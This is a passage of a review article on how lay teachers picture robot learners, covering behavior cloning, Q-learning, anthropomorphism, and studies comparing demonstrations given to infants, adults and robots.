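# Teachers' mental models of robot learners and anthropomorphic teaching

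## What a robot's teacher has to guess about the learner

In human-robot teaching, ordinary users rather than programmers get a robot to do a new task by showing it how, correcting it or rating what it does. Most of these users have never taught a machine. As Vollmer, Wrede and colleagues (2016) point out in *Pragmatic Frames for Teaching and Learning in Human–Robot Interaction*, their experience is in teaching other people, especially children. So they start with a picture of what a learner is like, which researchers call the teacher's mental model of the learner, and the robot may fit it badly.

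Suppose someone wants a robot arm to put away her cups. She takes the arm by the wrist, guides the gripper to a mug on the counter, closes it and carries the mug to the upper shelf. She does this with four mugs. Each run is a demonstration, an example of the task that the robot learns from. A teacher can give one by doing the task herself or by moving the robot. Then she lets the arm try alone and presses a green button when it does well and a red one when it does badly. Each press is evaluative feedback, a signal of how good or bad the behavior was. Teachers can also give this feedback with spoken praise or a number on a scale.

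People would offer a robot more than demonstrations and feedback if it could use it. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Teaching is a Process*, showed 34 people videos of two simulated robots learning, one to clean a room and the other to push a box of medicine across a table, and asked how they would help. The 204 answers included demonstrations and feedback, but also corrections to the last attempt, information such as a map of the room, and deliberate decisions to leave the robot alone. The discussion below is mainly about demonstrations and feedback, which a learning program handles very differently.

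### What the program does with the lesson

The simplest way for a robot to use a demonstration is to imitate it. While the teacher guides the arm, the robot records its sensor readings and the accompanying movements. In a method called behavior cloning, the program then fits a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, so that the arm makes roughly the recorded movements in similar situations. The survey *Embodied Robot Manipulation in the Era of Foundation Models* (2025) ranks this method as the most direct and most widely used where recordings of an expert's actions exist. *LeRobot* (2026), which presents an open-source library for robot learning, notes that the method removes the need to design a reward and reduces risky trial and error. But the policy does not represent the teacher's reason for putting the mugs on the upper shelf.

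Other programs infer from a demonstration what the demonstrator seems to want. *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) describes such a learner for a tidying task in which objects go into bins. The program represents each possible preference as a set of weights on features, such as how near the bin is or whether its color or shape matches the object. It assumes that the teacher usually picks a good bin, so after each example it raises the probability of the weights under which her choice would have been good. Preferences learned this way typically carry over to new tasks better than copied actions do.

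Learning from button presses requires reinforcement learning, in which the program searches for the policy that maximizes the long-run sum of numerical rewards, usually counting later rewards for less than immediate ones. When a person gives the rewards, this is called interactive reinforcement learning. In the classroom version that *Robots and Children that Learn Together* (2025) describes, a child tells the robot whether an answer was right or wrong, and the robot updates its policy accordingly.

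Q-learning is a standard way of doing this. The program stores, for every action in every situation, an estimate of the long-run reward that will follow. After each action it corrects one estimate, by a rule that *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms* (2022) sets out term by term:

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward + discount factor × best value in the next situation − old value)

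In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) had people train a simulated kitchen helper to bake a cake. They used a learning rate of 0.3, a discount factor of 0.75 and rewards between −1 and 1, which are realistic settings for an example. Suppose the arm is holding a mug over the shelf. Its stored value for opening the gripper there is 0.2, and the best value in the next situation is 0.4. The arm opens the gripper and the teacher sends +1, so the new value is 0.2 + 0.3 × (1 + 0.75 × 0.4 − 0.2) = 0.53. If she had sent nothing, the value would still have risen to 0.23, because the discounted value of the next situation, 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3, is higher than the stored 0.2.

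She would probably be surprised that this sum changes only one stored value. The simulated kitchen had about 10,000 situations with two to seven actions in each, so the program stored somewhere between 20,000 and 70,000 values. It would probably also surprise her that the reward always applies to the action the arm has just finished. If she presses green as the arm turns toward the next mug, meaning "yes, that one", the program rewards the turn and cannot treat the press as a hint about what to do next.

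### Seven things she cannot see

Teachers can tell how human pupils are doing from their confused or bored looks, nods, fidgeting and glances. Huang and colleagues stress how few of these cues a robot gives. When a robot learns from rewards, the teacher can at least watch what it does. During a demonstration, the robot only watches the teacher, so it can misunderstand without any outward sign.

A teacher has to fill the gaps in her knowledge of a robot with beliefs about it. Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025), in *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, describe mental models of robots as people's representations of them, including beliefs about what the robots can do and how they operate. A teacher's mental model of the learner is her set of beliefs about what the robot perceives, knows, wants, remembers and infers, and about when it learns. Richter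 and colleagues distinguish this model from her intentions. For example, her belief that the robot can tell a mug from a glass is part of her mental model, while wanting it to learn that mugs go on the upper shelf is an intention.

The teacher has to guess at least seven things about the robot: what it perceives, which features of the scene it uses, what it already knows, how far it generalizes, when it updates, what it remembers, and whether it takes her intentions into account.

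Teachers can easily misjudge what a robot perceives because they share a room with it. Thomaz, Lieven and colleagues, in *Interaction for Task Instruction and Learning*, warn that sharing a physical space does not give teacher and robot the same access to it, and that a robot that answers only "got it" may mislead the teacher into thinking they agree on which object she meant. Ramaraj (2021), in *Robots that Help Humans Build Better Mental Models of Robots*, describes an instructor who correctly tells a robot that a blue block is on a green block, only for the robot to reply that it doesn't see it. The robot's camera may be working well, but the robot has learned only the terms "small block" and "medium block". The instructor can't tell from the reply that the problem is a gap in prior knowledge rather than a failure of perception.

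The teacher also has to guess which features the robot uses and how it generalizes from them. If all four demonstration mugs are large and white and stand to the left of the sink, size, color, place and the handle all separate them equally well from everything else, and the teacher will tend to assume that the program has settled on whichever feature she had in mind. Whether the lesson extends to a small blue cup depends on the features the program has and how it uses them. A Q-learning table does not extend the lesson by itself, because the method, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning* notes, does not address generalization over large sets of situations and actions. Versions that replace the table with a neural network do spread an update to other situations, but the network determines which ones, and the teacher can't see this any more than she could see the table.

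How much a wrong guess about the learner hurts teaching depends on which guess is wrong. Huang and colleagues simulated teachers and learners in a sorting task with three bins and fifty objects. They gave the learner one of three defects that the teacher did not know about: a wrong starting belief about the preferences, a missing feature, or separately learned weights for each bin, so that nothing learned about one bin carried over to another. A learner with a wrong starting belief could still reach the right rule, and signals from it helped the teacher choose better examples. A learner with either of the other two defects could not learn the task, however many examples it got. Teachers who received no signals from the learner markedly overestimated how well it was doing. These simulated teachers knew exactly how the learner updated its beliefs after each example, whereas a person teaching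 a robot in a kitchen knows neither that nor the learner's defect.

A teacher has to guess when the robot learns. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) places robots on a scale by when they learn: never, once after the session ends, at intervals during it, or continuously. An arm that trains overnight on the day's recordings will handle the tenth mug as badly as the first. A teacher who believes it learns from each mug will conclude that her demonstrations are bad or that the arm is hopeless, and both conclusions may be wrong.

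Dallas and colleagues argue that teachers expect learning to go on throughout a lesson. They derive this from constructivism, a theory of human learning, and did not measure it, so it is better read as a hypothesis. They do have something firmer from their review of 20 published studies. In three of these the robot's scripted movements, gaze or responsiveness gave an appearance of learning where no learning took place, and teachers altered their demonstrations anyway, exaggerating actions and changing their timing. It seems that people settle the question of when a robot learns by watching how it behaves. (For the review as a whole, Dallas and colleagues inferred the teacher's view from how each robot displayed its updates. They did not interview the teachers.)

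A learning program's memory can be very unlike a person's. The Q-learning arm keeps the value 0.53 but no record of the occasion that produced it, so it cannot go back to the mug its teacher praised and reconsider what she meant. In the simulated kitchen, if a trainer sent several rewards within one cycle of the program, the learner registered only the latest, so pressing twice for emphasis would have counted as one reward.

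Finally, the teacher has to guess whether and how the robot accounts for her intentions. A Q-learning program treats her press as a number and has no model of why she pressed. The tidying robot of Huang and colleagues assumes that she is pursuing a goal and tries to infer it, but does not model why she chose this example over another. *What Do You Think I Think?* (2026) goes further, with a learner that models what the teacher believes about it and changes the form of its feedback when it detects a mistaken belief. These differences come from the robots' design, and the teacher cannot reliably judge them from a robot's appearance.

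### Mismatch, and the three claims built on it

A mental model mismatch is a difference between how a teacher believes a robot learns and how it actually learns. Richter and colleagues give an example from a puzzle game. A teacher wants to show a robot "different shapes and colors" and lays out three tokens in three colors, but two of the tokens are circles. The robot learns only that the colors must differ. A gap like this between what the teacher intended and what the robot learned is not necessarily evidence of a mismatch, because it can come from either a false belief about the robot or a slip in choosing tokens.

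A teacher can expect too little of a robot as well as too much, and modest expectations can be correct. In the chapter on task instruction, Thomaz and colleagues compare a future in which people are used to robots' limits to life with pets, where our expectations are "lower but accurate".

Anthropomorphic teaching is teaching a robot by methods that suit a human or animal mind, because the teacher assumes that the robot's mind is similar. If one teacher moves slowly in front of a robot because its camera is slow, and another does so because she would for a toddler, only the second is teaching anthropomorphically.

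Writers on the subject often move directly from the claim that people project their own experience onto a robot to the conclusion that they form a wrong mental model of it and teach it poorly. Richter and colleagues do this in the first paragraphs of their paper. The argument is plausible, but it contains three separate claims: people describe robots in human terms, they teach robots by the methods they use with children or pets, and those methods fail because the robot learns differently. Each claim needs its own evidence, because support for one does little to support the others.

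How people describe a robot learner depends partly on what they are asked. Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Can You See How I Learn?*, suspected that their own question about the learner's "brain" had encouraged people to use human terms. Even when people use such terms sincerely, their teaching may not be affected. Beierling, Richter and colleagues (2023), in *What you need to know about a learning robot*, had ten lay people train a robot arm to play miniature golf by marking which of its strokes they liked. The participants spoke of learning only as something human-like. Yet someone who pictures an eager pupil may well mark the same stroke as someone who pictures an optimization program.

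To show that people teach robots as they teach children or pets, a researcher has to compare how they teach each, ideally on the same task. The comparison should also include adult learners, since some habits are just good teaching. Live lessons complicate the comparison. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens argue that teachers change their signals to make up for the robot's faults, so a recorded session mixes their first assumptions with later corrections. Their own participants only watched, which avoids this problem but shows only what people say they would do. Some participants proposed to act as coaches. Others approached the robot as engineers or designers would, which differs from how most people teach a child or a dog.

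Showing that an anthropomorphic teaching habit fails requires knowing the robot's algorithm and measuring what the robot learns with and without the habit. For instance, a teacher may trust the robot to see the point behind an example. Huang and colleagues observe that people naturally infer one another's goals and so might expect robots to do the same. This expectation is wrong for a robot arm that clones behavior, but roughly right for one that infers preferences, provided its features can express what the teacher wants. The two arms could look identical, so the teacher may not be able to tell by sight which kind she is teaching.

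## What people think goes on inside a learning robot

A teacher who cannot see how a robot learns has to imagine it. *On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) presents a general psychological theory of what people draw on when they imagine how something nonhuman works. It defines anthropomorphism as the tendency to read humanlike characteristics, motivations, intentions or emotions into the behavior of nonhuman agents, and uses three factors to explain why people do this much more in some situations than in others.

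One factor is elicited agent knowledge, meaning the knowledge about humans that comes to mind when a person encounters an agent. People know humans better than anything else, so they use that knowledge to reason about an unfamiliar agent until they learn more about it. Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010), in *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, point to young children, who reason about animals as if they were people but do so less as they learn more about them. A humanlike shape makes knowledge about humans easier to call up. For robots, *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* adds that a humanlike voice, gestures and the impression that the robot belongs to the person's own group have the same effect.

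The other two factors are motives. Sociality motivation is the need for company. Lonely people are more inclined to anthropomorphize pets and gadgets, and when experimenters made people feel lonely, those people described their pets as more humanlike. Effectance motivation is the wish to understand, predict and control one's surroundings. In an early study of it, people rated two dogs and gave the less predictable one more human traits, but the dogs may have differed in other ways too. Waytz and colleagues therefore ran five experiments, and found that people attributed more of a mind to an agent when the experimenters made it seem less predictable or gave them an incentive to predict it correctly. In a sixth experiment, anthropomorphizing something made it seem more predictable and easier to understand.

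A teacher in the first hour of a robot's reinforcement learning is in this position. The robot tries actions partly at random, and she has a practical reason to predict what it will do. The theory gives good grounds to expect that she will think of the robot in human terms, but weaker grounds to expect that she will picture a child or a pet specifically, because the default model in the theory is oneself, or people in general.

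Experience with pets could shape what people expect of a machine that looks like an animal. *Human Mental Models of Humanoid Robots* (Lee, Lau and colleagues, 2005) describes an earlier experiment in which people played the Prisoner's Dilemma for real money against a person or a computer agent. In this game, each player can cooperate or can gain by betraying the other. People cooperated as much with an agent that looked like a person as with a real person. They cooperated markedly less with an agent that looked like a dog, except for dog owners, whose answers in a later survey suggested that they thought of the dog as cooperative. The experiment tested trust in a game rather than how people teach.

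### What a robot's origin suggests it knows

Lee and colleagues ran two experiments on what people assume a robot knows. Students at the University of Hong Kong watched a video of a robot talking with a Chinese experimenter. Half heard it speak Cantonese and were told that a Hong Kong university had built it. The others heard it speak English and were told that it came from Columbia University in New York. All were told that it understood both languages and 16 more. They then saw photographs of 14 landmarks and estimated, from 0 to 100%, how likely the robot was to recognize each one. The second experiment repeated the first with a different New York university, in case some students had not heard of Columbia. The average estimates were as follows.

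| Who knows the landmarks | New York robot, experiment 1 | Hong Kong robot, experiment 1 | New York robot, experiment 2 | Hong Kong robot, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in both cities | 92% | 89% | 89% | 89% |
| People in Hong Kong only | 64% | 83% | 77% | 88% |
| People in New York only | 58% | 57% | 68% | 69% |
| Few people in either city | 34% | 48% | 49% | 56% |

The students expected the robot to know what people know. They rated famous places, such as the Statue of Liberty, as far easier for it to recognize than obscure ones, such as an ordinary apartment building, though nothing in the video suggested this. Their estimates correlated with those that students in a comparable study had made about real people, at 0.85 for the Hong Kong robot and 0.76 for the New York one. If anything, they credited the robot with more knowledge than a person.

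The robot's origin had a smaller effect, mainly on estimates for Hong Kong landmarks. The students thought the Hong Kong robot was more likely than the New York robot to know these landmarks, by 19 percentage points in the first experiment and 11 in the second. For New York landmarks, their estimates for the two robots were within one percentage point of each other in both experiments. The students had lived in Hong Kong nearly all their lives and may have had a firmer idea of what a local would know there. The design also cannot separate the effect of the robot's birthplace from that of its language, because the two always changed together. The paper lists 60 participants for the first experiment, but the degrees of freedom in its tests match a sample of 30. This probably matters little for the conclusion, since the second experiment found much the same pattern.

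A robot that is fluent in one thing may mislead its teacher into assuming it knows another. If a robot arm in her kitchen answers her in good English, she may assume it knows what a mug is, though that assumption may not change how she teaches it.

### Watching a robot learn

The students in Hong Kong judged a robot's factual knowledge but never saw it learn. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert and colleagues showed people recordings of learning programs and asked what they thought was going on inside. The participants imagined themselves as teachers but could not intervene, so their answers don't reflect the adjustments teachers make in live lessons.

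In an interview study, nine people watched a Q-learning agent learn to steer an elf across a frozen lake, drawn as a grid of squares, without falling into the holes. Five were students who had already encountered reinforcement learning, and everyone got a short introduction to it. The participants thought aloud as they watched, and the interviewers asked them why the agent was acting as it did and what was going on in its "brain".

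The interviews produced 264 statements. The researchers grouped 50 of them under decision making, 36 under knowledge, 23 under goals and 18 under learning mechanisms. The other 137, more than half, included scattered remarks on perception, feelings and communicative signals. Of the four themes, people talked least about how the elf learned and more often about what it knew and how it chose, even though the instructions had asked them to report on the learning process rather than the behavior.

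Some of the statements were nearly right. One observer said that the program was "just mapping certain actions to certain states", which is a fair description of a Q-learning table. Another thought that the elf remembered stepping from one particular tile to another and finding water there, but the table holds no such memory. A third believed that the elf was trying to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although the reward included nothing for safety. In this game a fall ends the attempt without a reward, which is enough to make the program steer around the holes and appear cautious.

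Nine people are too few to show how common any of these beliefs are. Counting statements is also a poor measure of how strongly people anthropomorphize. Waytz and colleagues criticize an older experiment on these grounds. People in it who had no control over some moving marbles described them in more intentional terms, but they may just have had more to say about the marbles. In the interview study, participants who saw the learning process in six clips made about three times as many statements as those who saw two long videos. They also had three times as many videos to comment on, which could explain the difference, though Hilpert and colleagues take it as a sign that short clips bring out richer inferences.

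For the follow-up, a questionnaire study, the researchers recruited 34 adults aged 19 to 65 online. These are the people who watched the cleaning robot and the medicine-pushing arm in *Teaching is a Process*. To make the material less humanlike, the researchers had replaced the elf with the cone-shaped cleaning robot, the ice with a floor and the holes with vases. The robot, which still used Q-learning, had to clean two patches of dirt and leave by an exit without breaking anything. The arm used deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a reinforcement learning method for continuous movements in which one neural network chooses the movement and another estimates its long-run reward.

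Each of the 34 participants watched six clips, showing early, middle and late stages of each robot's training. After each clip they estimated how much of the task the robot had learned and answered four open questions about its goals, its knowledge, how it made decisions and how it learned. The researchers split the 816 answers into 1,105 statements. Within each theme they found three kinds of belief and a fourth kind of answer, which denied that the theme applied to the robot.

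| Theme | What observers attributed to the robot | What some observers denied |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Completing the task; doing it quickly, accurately or safely; learning about the surroundings | That it had any goal |
| Knowledge | What the task requires; how to carry it out; the layout and the objects | That it knew enough |
| Decision making | Random or exploratory choice; reliance on past experience; choice by expected outcome | That it made decisions |
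| Learning mechanisms | Exploring; feedback and practice; reasoning and memory | That it was learning |

The observers judged progress well. Their estimates rose steadily for both robots. In the early clips they thought the cleaning robot was learning faster than the arm, and later they thought the reverse, which matched the two programs' reward curves. People can evidently learn a good deal about how well a robot is doing by watching it practice.

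Observers learn less from it about how the robot improves. Some gave accounts that fit reinforcement learning, such as trial and error or "positive and negative feedback". Others attributed reasoning to the robot. One thought the cleaning robot had divided the room into quadrants and worked through them from right to left, learning where the obstacles were. The Q-learning program does not represent quadrants. It corrects one stored value at a time, and the robot follows an orderly path once enough values are right.

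The recordings may have encouraged such readings. The cleaning robot trained for 10,000 attempts, but the researchers saved its policy only once every 500 attempts and showed the resulting 20 or so stages in 94 seconds. A robot that becomes competent in a minute and a half looks much more like a person getting the idea than one that breaks vases for thousands of attempts.

Only eight statements, under 1% of the total, explicitly attributed machine learning or reinforcement learning to the robot, even though the participants had just read an introduction to reinforcement learning. This count is better evidence of people's vocabulary than of their understanding, because someone who says that a robot learns from reward and punishment has described reinforcement learning without naming it. The researchers classified such statements as learning from feedback.

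Early in training, observers often remarked that a robot lacked knowledge or was trying to learn about its surroundings, but by the last clips they hardly ever did. They rated all four themes as relevant to the robot's learning at every stage, and on the whole more relevant later. This fits somewhat poorly with the effectance account, on which people should see the most mind in a robot when its behavior is most erratic. The ratings don't test that account directly, because they measured how relevant goals or knowledge seemed, not how human the robot seemed. Still, observers were more ready to credit a robot with knowledge once its movements began to look purposeful than when it was blundering.

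### How far the questions supplied the answers

The questionnaire study can only partly confirm the four themes because its questions were built around them, although Hilpert and colleagues present it as confirmation. People asked what goals a robot in a video has will usually name some. Participants had also read a briefing before each task on the robot's objectives and what earned it reward, so an answer such as "find the exit" may only repeat the briefing. The interviews were less constrained, but they included the elf and the "brain", which may also have influenced the answers.

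Some participants questioned what the questions took for granted. One doubted that the robot had "any idea of a goal in mind", and others saw no decisions or no learning. This makes the positive answers somewhat more credible, since people evidently felt able to say no. The details participants invented are even better evidence. Some volunteered that the arm wanted to find out how far it could reach and that the cleaning robot wanted to map the area, though nobody had told them either.

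It is harder to know how literally they meant it. People can say that a robot "wants" something as loosely as they say that a car doesn't want to start. Waytz and colleagues treat anthropomorphic belief as a continuum from weak metaphor to sincere conviction. In their brain imaging, anthropomorphizing an object engaged regions similar to those people use to think about other people's minds. Epley comments in Chicago Booth's *are you looking at me* that perceiving a mind in an object "may not be mere metaphor". But activity in those regions cannot show that a particular observer of the cleaning robot would have stood by the word "knows" if pressed. A researcher could find out more by asking the observer to predict what the robot would do after someone moved a vase.

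One researcher did the primary coding in both studies. Senior colleagues reviewed the categories over 30 hours of discussion, and a workshop of 26 people checked the result, but nobody reported how often independent coders would have put the same statement in the same category. The boundary between learning from experience and learning by reasoning must often have been a matter of judgment. Claims about how often people made one kind of inference rather than another depend on these judgments, but the broad finding that people talk about robots' goals and knowledge does not depend much on them.

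The questionnaire also offers a small test of whether people base their picture of a robot on children and pets. Of the 34 participants, 20 had children and 23 owned a pet. If living with a child or a pet shaped the picture, these people should have described the robots differently from the rest, but an exploratory analysis found no major difference in which themes stood out. I would not read much into this, because the groups without children or pets were small and the people in them have presumably met plenty of both. Still, it fits the theory's suggestion that people start from a human mind in general.

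### What people would do to help

After answering questions about each clip, the participants said how they would help the robot. In *Teaching is a Process*, Hilpert and colleagues arrange these answers in a scheme they call TOSS, which stands for triggers, objectives, signals and strategies.

A trigger is something in the robot's behavior that makes a teacher want to step in. The answers suggested that people judge a behavior in three respects: whether it is a pattern or a single lapse, whether they compare it with the robot's own progress or with what the task demands, and whether they want more or less of it. One participant, who said "It fails to even touch the box," was comparing the arm's performance with the task. Another, who noted that its aim had improved a lot, was comparing it with earlier attempts. A teacher who judges by progress may praise a poor push because it is better than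 the last one, and a reinforcement learning program cannot detect that the standard was lenient.

An objective is what the teacher hopes to change. Some participants wanted better movements, such as slower or more systematic ones, and some wanted the robot to master a subtask or avoid a mistake. Others wanted it to know something, and proposed to tell the cleaning robot where the dirt and the vases were, or to "give it a goal". Hilpert and colleagues infer that people assume a robot has an internal model of the world that they can update by telling it facts. The Q-learning robot can't learn this way, because its table has no entry for a fact like "the vase is by the door".

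This is the study's most interesting result for anyone designing a robot learner, but the order of the questionnaire weakens it. *Teaching is a Process* presents the answers as people's unbiased intuitions about teaching. But just before participants said how they would help, they had answered a question about what knowledge the robot had in the same clip. Some of them probably carried that idea into their next answer.

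People teach with signals, which range from feedback to a deliberate decision to hold back. One participant would have avoided moving anything once the robot had started to learn the best path. This person understood that the cleaning robot's learning depended on how the room was arranged. Its stored values suited one arrangement and could mislead it in another.

A strategy is the teacher's general approach. The participants who acted as coaches proposed to watch, correct and encourage the robot. The engineers wanted to change the robot by adding a sensor for large objects, a clip-like hand to grip the medication or a function to optimize its movements. This approach would not work with a child. The designers wanted to change the task, for example by putting fewer vases in the room. Parents and dog trainers also rearrange a room to make a lesson easier, so the designers may still have thought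 of the robot as a pupil. Two other strategies, letting the robot explore by itself and only supervising one that seemed to have mastered the task, would suit a child as well as a machine.

The engineers' suggestions show that people can think of a learning robot as a machine when the question allows it. In most experiments on robot teaching, participants get a feedback button or a robot arm to guide, so they have to act as coaches whatever they believe. Hilpert and colleagues suspect that in real lessons, teachers coach until the robot seems to have reached the limit of its abilities and only then turn to changing the robot or the task, but this is unconfirmed.

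People who thought about the robot in engineering terms could also misunderstand it. One participant wrote that the robot "needs to be programmed to learn from its mistakes", but both robots were reinforcement learners and had been learning from their mistakes throughout the video. This participant saw the robot as a machine missing a function, so the mental model mismatch was not especially anthropomorphic.

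## Whether people speak and move for robots as they do for children and pets

People may not teach a robot the way their descriptions of it suggest, so researchers also record adults teaching a child, another adult or a robot, and compare how they speak and move. Small children are a useful comparison because adults change their speech and movements for them in measurable ways.

### How adults speak and move for infants

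Infant-directed speech, or motherese, is the way adults talk to babies. It is higher and more varied in pitch than speech to other adults, with shorter sentences, more pauses and more repetition. Researchers measure pitch as the frequency at which the vocal folds vibrate, and pitch range as the difference between the highest and lowest frequencies. They also count the words in each utterance, time the silences and count repeated phrases. Herberg, Saylor and colleagues (2008) explain in *Audience-Contingent Variation in Action Demonstrations for Humans and Computers* that a wider pitch range and more frequent pauses may help infants notice where one unit of speech ends and the next begins. Schreiner (2020) adds that the exaggerated melody seems to hold infants' attention on what they hear, which should help them learn.

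Adults also move differently for infants. Brand, Baldwin and Ashburn, who called this way of moving motionese, filmed parents showing new objects to an infant or an adult, and had people who did not know the hypothesis code the recordings. Nagai and Rohlfing (2009) report in *Computational Analysis of Motionese Toward Scaffolding Robot Action Learning* that with infants the parents came closer, interacted more and showed more enthusiasm, and that their movements were larger, simpler and more repetitive.

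Later studies replaced the coders' judgments with tracking. Rohlfing and her coworkers tracked parents as they stacked cups and found more and longer pauses in the demonstrations for infants. The parents also broke up a rounded movement into several straight ones. Masataka observed that deaf mothers signed more slowly to their deaf infants than to a deaf friend, with more repetition and exaggeration. Hearing infants also paid more attention to these signs than to ordinary ones. They presumably had little experience of sign language, so the movement itself probably attracted them.

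Motionese may also show learners that a part of a demonstration is meant for them. Thomaz and colleagues describe a theory called natural pedagogy, in which teachers signal this by slowing down, pointing, exaggerating and using their gaze. A pause can therefore help an infant both by making a movement easier to see and by showing that it matters. A robot that has no model of its teacher's intentions can benefit only from the movement being easier to see.

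The results depend on how researchers measure movement. By one measure of smoothness, Rohlfing and Jungmann found smaller movements for infants than for adults. Herberg and colleagues found a weak tendency toward larger movements when people taught a toddler. Herberg's group suspects that the earlier analysis included gestures such as pointing, which are not part of the action and can change the average size of a movement.

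Parents also vary their style from child to child. In *Mothers adjust their demonstrations based on children's imitation task performance*, Nagata and Hiraki tracked the hands of 32 mothers as they showed their two- to three-year-olds how to use a new toy. The mothers moved differently depending on how well the child had copied them. A fair comparison with a robot would therefore need a child and a robot that respond in similar ways, which is hard to arrange.

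### Teaching a toddler, an adult and a computer

Earlier studies that Herberg and colleagues review gave conflicting hints about whether people would treat a machine as they treat a person. People with a computer teammate moved their opinions toward its answers, as they would with a human teammate. But people who solved problems by text message used fewer words about the relationship when their partner was a computer than when it was a person.

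Herberg and colleagues tested this with demonstrations. They asked 36 adults to teach three tasks to three learners: a three-year-old, an adult from the Yanomami people of the Amazon, and a computer with a camera and a robotic arm. They described the adult as unfamiliar with Western culture so that participants would not assume he already knew the tasks. All three learners were only pictures on a stand, so no learner's behavior could affect the lesson. The tasks were sorting colored cards, tying a shoe and solving the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving rings of different sizes from one tube to another. Participants had to teach without speaking, and they demonstrated each task to all three learners before starting the next.

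The researchers counted five social signals: looks at the picture, points, smiles, repetitions and deliberate mistakes, which participants usually made with a shake of the head. Sensors on the participants' wrists recorded their position about 30 times a second. From these recordings the researchers calculated five measures of movement:

- Speed is how fast the hand moves on average.
- Path length is how far it travels in one movement.
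- Path efficiency is the straight-line distance divided by the path length. A hand that travels 60 cm to reach a mug 40 cm away has an efficiency of 0.67.
- Pace is the time the hand spends moving divided by the time it spends pausing.
- Pause abruptness is how sharply the hand slows down just before a pause.

The results for the computer did not consistently resemble those for either person.

| Measure | Demonstrations for the computer | Closest match |
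|---|---|---|
| Looks, points, smiles, deliberate mistakes | Fewer per second than for the toddler or the adult | Neither |
| Repetitions | Fewer than for the toddler; perhaps fewer than for the adult | Adult, if either |
| Speed | Faster than for both | Neither |
| Path length | Longer than for the adult; no clear difference from the toddler | Toddler |
| Pause abruptness | Sharper than for the toddler; no clear difference from the adult | Adult |
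| Path efficiency, pace | No clear difference from the two people taken together | Unclear |

The difference in social signals is the most secure finding because it was large and held in comparisons with both people. The evidence on movement is weaker. Together, the five movement measures gave a p-value of 0.06, meaning that differences at least this large would appear about 6% of the time if the learner had no effect. Where there was no clear difference, the experiment may have been too small to detect one.

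Herberg and colleagues think people leave out social signals for a computer because they do not expect it to understand intentions. A teacher who repeats a step for a child means "watch this part" and expects the child to understand that he need not do it twice. A robot that clones behavior might well learn to do the step twice, so it makes sense not to repeat it for such a robot. In this respect, the participants' picture of the learner was probably more accurate than an anthropomorphic one.

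People sped up for the computer, whereas they should have slowed down if they simply thought it was less capable in general. The researchers suggest that the participants may have been partly imitating how they imagined a machine would move. If so, they were adapting to the learner in a way that has little to do with making the task easier to learn.

Three features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to robots. The computer had no face and was described in deliberately mechanical terms. In another experiment that the researchers cite, people divided an action into units in much the same way for a humanlike robot as for a person, but differently for a computer. In the main experiment, participants also taught the same task to all three learners in a row, which may have encouraged them to look for differences. In a pilot study without this arrangement, only two of ten measures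 differed between a computer and a person, though the pilot's tasks were also harder.

The third limitation is that participants' demonstrations for the pictured toddler and the pictured adult were much alike, except that they smiled more at the toddler and paused less abruptly. This makes the experiment a weak test of whether people teach a computer like a child. Nagai and Rohlfing cite work by Levin, a coauthor of this experiment, as evidence that people adapt their teaching to a pictured computer much as they do to a pictured infant. This experiment supports that claim only for the size of the movements, and not very strongly.

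### Teaching an infant and a simulated robot

*Mindful tutors* (Fischer, Foth and colleagues, 2011) compared speech as well as movement. Parents explained everyday objects to their own infants, who could not yet talk, and other participants explained the same objects to a simulated robot. The two groups differed considerably on almost all measures.

This comparison is evidence against the idea that people simply transfer baby talk to robots. In one version of that idea, people apply social habits to computers without thinking about it. In another, they have ready-made styles of speech, called registers, for particular kinds of listener, and use the infant register when a robot seems to know little. Either version could still explain a few shared features, but the evidence does not support wholesale copying. The comparison is weakened by a difference in relationships, since the parents knew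 and loved their infants, while the other participants had no such relationship with the robot. It also included no adult learners, so it cannot establish whether people spoke to the robot as they would to an adult.

*People Modify Their Tutoring Behavior in Robot-Directed Interaction for Action Learning* (Vollmer et al., 2009) compared how people demonstrate actions to adults, to infants of 8 to 11 months, and to a simulated robot. People moved their hands more slowly for infants than for adults, and more slowly still for the robot. However, the demonstrations for the robot and for infants changed in different ways over the course of the lesson.

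Herberg and colleagues found the opposite for speed, with participants moving fastest for the computer. The most obvious difference between the experiments is that the simulated robot responded during teaching, whereas the computer was a still picture. Scripted movements and gaze were enough to change people's demonstrations in the studies that Dallas and colleagues reviewed, so teachers may slow down when they see a learner trying to follow, and rely on their ideas about machines when they don't. The experiments also differed in their tasks and the children's ages, so this explanation needs a direct test.

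If it is right, "like a child" partly describes what the learner does. Nagai and Rohlfing suggest something similar. They report that a simulated robot that looked at whatever stood out in the scene led people to change their movements much as parents do for infants. They think this way of looking made the robot seem infantlike.

### What a robot can get from motionese

A robot watching a demonstration has to work out which parts of the scene matter. When a teacher puts a mug on a shelf, her face, sleeve and free hand are in view too. Nagai and Rohlfing proposed that motionese could help a robot that knows nothing about the task. They tested this with a program by Itti and colleagues that finds the most salient parts of a video, those that stand out most from their surroundings.

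The program first extracts five features from the video: color, brightness, the orientation of edges, flicker and motion. For each feature it compares a fine version of the image with coarser ones, which reveals spots that differ from what is around them. It puts the resulting maps on a common scale, strengthens maps with only a few peaks and weakens maps with many. Then it adds them up:

saliency of a spot = color + brightness + orientation + flicker + motion

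Each term is the value of that feature's map at the spot. All five have equal weight because choosing better weights would require knowledge of the task. In each frame, the program selects the spots whose saliency exceeds 90% of the highest value.

Suppose a teacher carries a white mug across a dark counter. While she moves, her hand and the mug are nearly the only moving things in view, so the motion map has few peaks and the program selects the hand and mug. If she stops, motion no longer contributes much, and the mug's brightness and edges may make it stand out. Her pause can therefore help the program select the relevant object, even though it has no concept of a mug.

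Nagai and Rohlfing ran the program on videos of 15 parents showing how to stack four colored cups, first to their own infants of 8 to 11 months and then to their spouses. They compared what the program selected in the two seconds before the task, during the task (13 seconds on average), and in the two seconds after it.

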